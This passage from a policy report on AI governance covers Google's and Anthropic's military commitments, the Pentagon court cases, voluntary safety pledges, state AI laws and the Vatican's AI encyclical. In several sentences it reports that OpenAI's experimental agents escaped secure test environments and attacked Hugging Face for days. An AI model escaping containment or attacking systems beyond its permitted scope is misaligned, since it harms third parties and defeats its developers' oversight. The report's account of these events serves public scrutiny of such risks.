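Pichai published Google's AI Principles six days later. They listed four applications that Google would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and uses that contravene international law and human rights. *Google introduces 'AI principles' that prohibit its use in weapons* (Coldewey, 2018) quotes Pichai's assurance that the principles were "concrete standards" that would affect business decisions.

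Google's pledge gave staff less than they had asked for. Pichai said Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, according to AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018). The weapons pledge covered only technologies whose main purpose was to injure people or directly help to do so. Kelleher (2018) was sceptical from the first day, titling his article *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*.

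The petition and the resignations ended Google's work on Maven, and they probably also explain why the principles appeared when they did. The principles cannot have ended that work, because Greene announced the decision before they were published. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* reports that Google had been working on a patchwork of such policies for years, so it might eventually have published something similar without the protest, though a ban on weapons would have been less likely.

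The principles may have influenced later decisions. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its AI Principles. But it also said it lacked some of the required security certifications, and Amazon was the favourite to win, so Google may have given up little by withdrawing. A better example came that December, when Google said it would not sell a general-purpose facial recognition service until it had worked through the policy questions. Its closest competitors, Amazon and Microsoft, were already selling such services, so Google gave up revenue by waiting, though it might have made the same decision for fear of bad publicity.

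Over time Google returned to defence work without changing its AI principles. In 2021 it agreed to supply cloud services to the Israeli government, and in 2022 the Pentagon chose it as one of four suppliers for JEDI's successor, worth up to $9 billion. In 2024 Google dismissed dozens of employees after sit-in protests against the Israeli contract. The principles were still in force then, but the employees who had won them had much less power.

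### Google removes its pledges

On 4 February 2025, Google deleted its list of AI applications it would not pursue. *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) reports that the list was still on the company's website on 30 January. In the new text, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and alignment with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" (Jersey Evening Post, 2025).

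In a blog post, James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, gave two reasons for revising the principles. The first was that AI had changed quickly since 2018 and spread far beyond its original niche. The second, quoted in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025), was that democracies should lead its development. The first reason explains why Google might want to revise the principles, but not why it should remove the ban on weapons, since more capable AI makes weapons more dangerous. The second is a real argument for supplying a democratic government's army, and people who sincerely hold it would have objected to the 2018 pledge too.

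Critics, including the American privacy organisation EPIC in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), described Google's change as breaking a promise. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) pointed out that it came a few weeks after Pichai had attended Donald Trump's inauguration. Competition may have mattered as much as politics, because OpenAI had dropped its own general ban on military uses a year earlier.

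### The classified deal of 2026

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The agreement states that the technology "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But experts consulted for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said that this wording imposes no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI, said that Google must also remove technical safeguards if they prevent the government from doing something lawful.

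The 2018 principles might not have stopped this deal. Gemini is a general-purpose model whose main purpose is not to injure anyone, so Google's lawyers could have argued that the weapons pledge did not apply. Google would have found it harder to reconcile a promise not to pursue certain uses with a deal that gave up any power to veto them. With the list removed, Google did not have to reconcile the two. Turner, a researcher who tried to stop the deal, reports in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Hassabis insisted the principles "haven't changed". They may not have changed since 2025, but the exclusions that Google announced after Maven were gone.

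Nearly 600 employees signed an open letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and the number later reached about 1,000. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military. Current and former employees gave Nolan reasons why their protest was weaker than in 2018. Layoffs had made people more cautious, and Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. Some staff did not know about the letter. Competitors had accepted similar terms, so Google could also argue that refusing would put it at a disadvantage.

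The protest continued in June, when a Google director resigned over the Pentagon contracts, according to *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026). Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, resigned in October. She objected to the company's current military contracts rather than to a speculative AI catastrophe (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

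On 12 November two British unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, which settles disputes over union recognition, to order a ballot at DeepMind. About 1,000 staff would be eligible for membership, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). A union official said that management had treated earlier talks as "box-ticking", while Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith throughout. A union would be harder to ignore than a petition, but compulsory recognition in Britain normally covers bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, so it would not by itself give staff a say over military contracts.

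### Anthropic's two limits

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024 and gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its ordinary ones, permitting offensive cyber operations, for example, but they prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon did not see these limits as a security risk at the time, and it cleared the company for classified work after 18 months of vetting.

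In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. Nolan's legal experts agree with him about the law. American authorities can buy data about people from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI, which could amount to mass surveillance without being illegal. The clause would therefore have allowed surveillance that Anthropic's terms prohibited.

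Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the Trump administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to compel the company to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He formally designated it a supply-chain risk on 3 March, under two laws.

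### The government's argument

The Pentagon's officials and lawyers argued that the law and elected leaders should decide what the armed forces may do, which was a better case than Trump's complaint that Anthropic was a "radical left, woke company". If a supplier adds its own limits, a commander may have to ask whether a lawful operation breaches a contract. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company told him officials would have to call it in real time to request an exception. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either prohibited purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Its objection was therefore mostly about who would decide how the armed forces could use Claude.

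Officials also doubted that Claude would work when they needed it. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection to that use. But Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), which supports the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

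These are good reasons to buy from another company, but weaker reasons to treat Anthropic as a security threat. Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could switch suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do so. Days before he signed the designation, Hegseth had threatened to compel the company to keep supplying Claude. The morning after he signed it, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "we are very close here".

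### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, because challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, DC. Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in the California case. A month later the appeals court ruled against it, two to one, in the Washington case.

| | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
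|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement law known as section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | "An adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who might sabotage or "manipulate" a product |
| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
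| Free speech | Unlawful retaliation | No violation |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Outcome | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the 2018 law is broader than section 3252. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252. But the courts drew opposite conclusions about the government's motive and differed on how much control Anthropic has.

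Lin found that the usage terms were a "purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and it could not change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas instead emphasised the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude. He wrote that these had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. The incident that Lin discussed involved a public health agency using the ordinary commercial version. Katsas added that Anthropic could change the model's behaviour in each new version, and that the Pentagon could not be expected to keep using old ones. The majority accepted that the company's intentions were noble but held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive.

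Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the law for deceptive and subversive acts, not for a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that, under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labelled a security threat. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, similarly argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling makes ordinary licensing terms risky for military suppliers.

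Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018. As of late November, the court had not announced a decision, so the designation under the 2018 law remained in force.

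### Staff, customers and the state

Google could delete its pledge without asking anyone, but the Pentagon needed Anthropic's agreement to remove the limits in its contract, which is why the dispute became public. The contract gave Anthropic little power to police how the Pentagon used Claude, but it set specific limits that the company could refuse to drop. That protection still depended on Anthropic's leaders, who could have accepted the Pentagon's clause, just as the company has revised its voluntary safety pledges.

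Several companies also faced the Pentagon's demand at about the same time, which makes their responses unusually good to compare. OpenAI, xAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia accepted similar terms, and only Anthropic refused. OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's red lines and signed anyway, so having stated a principle does not explain the difference. Anthropic said that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had started the company. Its leaders' convictions probably explain why the limits were in the contract and why the company kept them when they became expensive.

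Google's staff could apply that pressure in 2018, when executives feared losing them. By 2026 they could embarrass the company but not change its decision. Employees of Google and OpenAI filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, as did a group of Catholic moral theologians and ethicists, but the majority ruled for the government.

Customers put pressure on AI companies both for and against limits on military use. Nolan reports that some boycotted ChatGPT after OpenAI signed its deal, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Anthropic appears to have gained some customers and goodwill by refusing, according to evidence in the appeals court's April order, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).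 But the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the company also told the court it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts. Companies that sell to the military had a strong reason to avoid Claude, especially while Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic seemed to be in force. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the government's lawyers later interpreted the designation more narrowly, telling the California court that contractors could still use Claude for non-military work.

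In the European cases, officials could turn a declaration into law. Here the limits were meant to restrict the American government, which was the customer but also had legal powers that no ordinary customer has. Congress could prohibit autonomous weapons or mass surveillance regardless of who supplied the software, but a company's refusal covers only its own products. The Pentagon continued Maven without Google. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, to use AI on its classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

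## Open letters and voluntary safety commitments, 2023 to 2026

A company that slows down for safety has the same problem Anthropic had with the Pentagon, which is that its rivals can carry on without it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of powerful technologies, tried to avoid this problem by asking every AI laboratory to pause at once, but none did. The narrower promises that companies made to governments in 2023 and 2024 had more effect. Versions of them are now in the laws of three American states and in a code that supplements the EU's AI Act. But the American laws mostly require a company to follow a safety plan it wrote itself.

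### Three open letters

The March 2023 letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. If the laboratories would not agree, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Because the letter named a threshold and a period, anyone could check whether companies complied. In May, Google announced that it was training Gemini, and in December it advertised the largest version as better than GPT-4 on most tests. Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, two weeks before the letter appeared. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies, which he thought were in a "race to the bottom".

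The Future of Life Institute (FLI) claims more success in politics. Its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) credits the letter with starting the global conversation about AI risk, and lists the stricter draft of the EU's AI Act, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House that followed. But ChatGPT had been out for four months when the letter appeared, and politicians had already begun to worry about it. *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) repeats the claim that the letter sparked a debate, but its other description of the letter, as representing a "widespread and rapidly growing concern", is easier to support.

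The best evidence that the letter had political influence is a reply from a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act, including both lead negotiators. In April 2023 they wrote that they found parts of the letter alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed political attention, and they promised rules for such systems. They were already discussing those rules, so the letter did not give them the idea, though it may have made their work more urgent.

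In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), another American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". It contained no specific demands, which helps explain why the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could sign it alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. Ursula von der Leyen read the sentence out in her annual address to the European Parliament that September. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, announced an international summit on AI safety eight days after the statement was published. But he had met the same three executives the week before its publication, so their private lobbying is as plausible a cause of the summit as the statement.

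In its next major open letter, in October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called on governments to ban the development of superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI vastly more capable than humans, and names Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, among the signatories. The Center for AI Safety put the number of signatories at over 50,000, including five Nobel laureates and several religious leaders. Researchers have since drafted an international agreement that could postpone superintelligence for decades, but no country has enacted a ban.

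OpenAI paused training in 2026 because of accidents, not open letters. Fortune reported in September that the company was pausing for a second time after its AI agents had again escaped from a supposedly secure test environment.

### The White House commitments, scored

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test their models for dangers before release, share information about risks, protect their unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy to run it), reward outsiders who reported flaws, help users recognise AI-generated content, publish their models' abilities and limits, study the risks to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple a year later.

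Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They searched what each of the 16 companies had published about itself up to the end of 2024. A company scored a point for each question where these documents showed it had done what it promised. Press reports and leaks did not count.

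The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had the six highest scores. Companies that signed early tended to score higher than those that signed late.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no public proof, and companies had promised public reports on only some of these subjects. Silence is easiest to justify on weight security, since a detailed description of a company's defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that some signatories hardly develop models at all. The July text covered only models more powerful than any then available, so read literally it required little of most companies. The real record on weight security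 is therefore probably better than 17 per cent, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

Like de Laat, Wang and colleagues included no uncommitted companies for comparison. OpenAI had already hired outsiders to test GPT-4 before signing. The Frontier Model Forum is the clearest candidate for an effect of the commitments. The signatories had promised to create or join a body for sharing safety information, and five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum.

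Wang and colleagues blame much of the uncertainty on the design of the commitments, because the White House had not required anyone to report on progress. They suggest that companies publish a report six months after making such a promise, explaining what they did and which of those actions they would not otherwise have taken.

### A promise with a deadline

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments were more precise. Sixteen companies made them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, explaining which risks from its most advanced models it would consider intolerable and how it would keep them below that level. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks that low.

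In 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted 12 of the 20 signatories as having published frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before Seoul. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs on the day the Paris summit opened or in the eight days before it. They might have written frameworks eventually, but the timing is hard to explain without the deadline. The evidence that the Seoul promise changed these three companies' conduct is better than what Wang and colleagues could find for most of the White House promises, but it is evidence only that they published a document. The signatories that missed the deadline faced no penalty.

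### From promises to statutes

California was the first American state to make the frameworks compulsory. Its legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then convened a group of experts, and in July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, rewrote another bill, SB 53, to follow their advice, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed SB 53 that September.

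*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that because companies know most about their own models, California's SB 53 lets them design their own precautions, requires them to disclose these, and gives officials some means of checking. The report credits SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as combining safety frameworks with transparency and incident reporting.

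| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it | Give it to the EU's AI Office and follow it; publish a summary where necessary |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
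| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on the most powerful models. The penalties are for breaching the Act itself. Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both must still obey the Act.

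The promise to protect model weights needed little rewording to become law. In 2023, companies told the White House that they would invest in cybersecurity for unreleased weights. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their cybersecurity practices for unreleased weights in their frameworks, and to follow them. The state can also penalise a developer for a materially false statement about whether it has followed its framework. A company that scored zero on this item in the study by Wang and colleagues would now have to publish something about these practices if it were large enough for SB 53 to cover, though it could leave out details whose disclosure would weaken its security.

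The most demanding promise made in Seoul did not become law in the United States. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, but it does not forbid them to release one that could. New York's legislature had voted for such a ban and for fines of up to $30 million, but both were removed in the changes Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated before signing. The EU code comes closest to the Seoul promise because its signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable by criteria they set in advance.

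The companies' promises clearly contributed to SB 53. California's legislators wrote in the bill's findings that major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough. Anthropic endorsed the bill partly because it would write existing practice into law. It is less clear that California needed the promises to legislate. Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have gone further than SB 53, three months before the Seoul summit. The promises probably made a law easier to pass, because companies could not easily call their own practices unworkable. They may also have weakened it by giving legislators a modest text to settle on. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them.

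### The first tests of SB 53

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance", and the magazine reported that a violation could cost the company millions of dollars. Before SB 53, the same complaint would have been about a broken promise. But the dispute was about how to interpret a framework that OpenAI had written itself, and companies can avoid such disputes by writing vaguer ones.

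In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, state officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack. Under that law, SB 53, a developer's loss of control over a model normally counts as a reportable incident only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill.

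California therefore had to use its ordinary powers of investigation. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena in September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He later complained that the company had sent little more than public material and redacted messages, though it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Ziosi and her co-authors see SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence for later laws. By that measure, the law's incident rules failed their first serious test, because the state learned the number of incidents from an investigation rather than from the reports the law was meant to generate.

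Congress could still override all three state laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Later drafts in Congress offered more in exchange for overriding the states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal from June 2026, which a safety group criticised as doing too little about dangerous AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would also override the states, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither has become law. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive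 the Democrats' victory in the November midterms, though she thinks a federal standard could follow.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had gone further than most companies. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, it promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough, regardless of what its competitors did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, in the same week as the Pentagon's ultimatum. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic now says it would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised regular public reports on the risks of its models.

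Kaplan reasonably argues that the world might be no safer if Anthropic paused and less careful companies did not. But that was also true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise to pause and gained a reputation for caution from it. Anthropic withdrew the promise as pausing was becoming more expensive, which is when such a promise matters most.

SB 53 did not prevent the change. Under the law, a developer must follow its framework but can rewrite it if it publishes the new version and the reasons for it within 30 days. In any case, Anthropic had published a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document.

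A coalition of critics attacked Anthropic in *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before the company first sold shares to the public. They wrote that Anthropic warned about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first", and that it had "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the organisers cited the February decision. Anthropic did weaken its pledge to pause, but "quietly" is unfair because Kaplan had explained that decision to a national magazine.

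The signatories had little else in common. They included Nate Soares, who runs an institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who wants AI to advance faster. At least one, Igor Babuschkin, runs another AI company. The role of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is unclear. CAIS says in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it "joined" the coalition, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in its newsletter, *AISN #86*, that CAIS led the statement.

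More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. The statement seems not to have deterred investors. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that the share sale raised more than $81 billion, the most in history, and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. The sale might have raised more without the statement, but any loss was too small to matter much to the company.

PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing down in an essay a few weeks before the company filed to sell shares in October. His position is consistent with Kaplan's if he meant that everybody should slow down together. But competitors who agree to restrict what they sell may be breaking antitrust law. In September 2026, customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies had coordinated a slowdown and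 so reduced the value of subscriptions. According to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs did not object to companies asking the government for regulation. If they win, companies could not safely agree to the kind of pause that FLI requested in 2023 unless a government ordered or at least permitted it.

### When statements become evidence

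A voluntary promise can have legal consequences even if no AI law mentions it. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, can act against a company that misleads customers about something that matters to them. In 1998 it used this power against GeoCities, a web-hosting company that had broken privacy promises no general law had required it to make. State attorneys general have similar powers, and in 2026 two of them used theirs against OpenAI.

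Florida sued first, on 1 June. The state accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting the safety and reliability of its products (ConsumerAffairs, 2026). The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. It begins with the words "Not so" and a footnote to OpenAI's page on parental controls.

California followed on 16 November, after the Hugging Face attack, with a suit that also accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). California Attorney General Bonta argues in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, that these assurances were misleading, and that the company broke its own internal policies.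 The two laws cited on the complaint's first page, California's general statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance, were not written for AI. To prove deception, the state will have to show that the assurances were likely to mislead people. Precise promises carry more legal risk than vague ones because a statement such as "we monitor every test" is easier to disprove than a commitment to fairness.

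Four non-profits had sued five developers on 12 November, relying mostly on the companies' own warnings. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they ask a San Francisco court to act against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI business. They quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". They also cite Musk on "civilization destruction", a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and Mark Zuckerberg's concern about keeping control of superintelligence.

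Courts generally allow a party's own statements as evidence against it, and the companies' statements would help show that they knew about the danger, but not that they broke the law. To establish that, the plaintiffs allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computers. Private plaintiffs under this law must also have lost money or property themselves. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups say they had to divert resources from other work, presumably to meet this requirement.

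Some of the quotations are weaker than others. Altman made his remark months before OpenAI existed, and any cautious executive might say what Zuckerberg said. The plaintiffs also want the court to stop all five companies from developing or releasing new models, which is a lot to ask of a state trial judge. California's case rests on specific assurances and a specific attack, so it has a better chance of changing how a company behaves.

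If courts accept these arguments, company lawyers will have a reason to discourage both warnings and promises, although other laws require companies to make some of each. A company that sells shares must tell investors about serious risks, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* indicates how much Anthropic felt obliged to disclose. The non-profits were quoting an updated version of that filing two days after its date, including a warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. SB 53 similarly requires large developers to publish a framework whether or not they want to make promises, but it does not require them to promise very much.

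## Magnifica Humanitas: the first months of an encyclical on AI

The Vatican first tried voluntary AI principles. In February 2020, the Pontifical Academy for Life, Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and an Italian minister signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics. Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), released on 25 May 2026, has had a much larger audience. Lobbyists and a congressman are already using it to press for regulation, but there is little sign yet that any government or company has acted differently because of it. One commentator did link it to an executive order that Donald Trump signed eight days after its release.

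### The Rome Call

The Rome Call has six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Microsoft had published six nearly identical principles in 2018: transparency, inclusiveness, accountability, fairness, reliability and safety, and privacy and security. It therefore promised little new by signing. IBM also had its own principles before it signed. Jewish and Muslim leaders added their names in 2023, and the network equipment company Cisco did so in 2024. Signatories do not have to report what they have done and face no penalty for doing nothing.

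If signing the Rome Call changed anything, the effect would most likely show in facial recognition, which the Call singles out as a technology that needs new regulation. In June 2020, less than four months after the signing ceremony, two signatories restricted their sales. IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until Congress had regulated it. But Amazon, which had not signed, suspended police use of its own system in the same week. A Minneapolis police officer had killed George Floyd two weeks earlier, and the protests that followed explain all three decisions, including Amazon's, which the Rome Call could not explain.

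### What Leo XIV asks for

Leo signed his encyclical on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, and presented it in person ten days later, a task that popes usually leave to cardinals. The encyclical is about 42,000 words long, according to Brookings' *Understanding Pope Leo's AI encyclical* (2026). Leo agrees with the critics of declarations like the Rome Call, writing that "it is not enough to invoke ethics in the abstract."

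Pope Leo XIV wants lawmakers to provide "robust legal frameworks" and "independent oversight", as quoted in National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV's Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill*. He complains that AI often forces workers to keep up with machines, and would prefer developers to design "machines to work with those who work". To prevent new forms of slavery in the digital economy, he asks for transparent supply chains, ethical due diligence and cooperation among online platforms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pope's Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times*.

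His instruction to armies is much more definite. He says AI in warfare must be subject to "the most rigorous ethical constraints", and that "it is not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems".

A legislator could put the rule on lethal decisions into a bill almost unchanged, although the bill would have to define "entrust". A soldier with ten seconds to approve a target chosen by software formally makes the decision, but may do little more than press a button. David Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, raises the harder case of Ukraine, which uses AI with autonomous weapons to defend itself against Russia. Few people would deny it those weapons. Leo accepts self-defence "in the strictest sense", but that does not settle whether a country may use such weapons to defend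 itself.

The other requests are about as general as Leo XIII's request for a just wage, and none specifies an authority, a penalty or a type of AI system. Their influence on a later law would also be hard to trace, because much of their content is familiar. Scheffer reads the encyclical as an updated statement of corporate social responsibility and notes that it closely follows existing international law. France, for example, has required large companies to carry out human rights due diligence since 2017.

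Leo's most distinctive word is "disarm". At the launch he said that AI "now demands to be disarmed", according to Fortune (2026). In the encyclical he explains that he means freeing AI from a mentality of "armed" competition, which he thinks is economic and cognitive as well as military. The American bishops' lobbyist already uses the word more practically, to mean slowing down. Leo will probably have influenced any future bill or speech that refers to disarming AI, in either sense.

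### Who has taken it up

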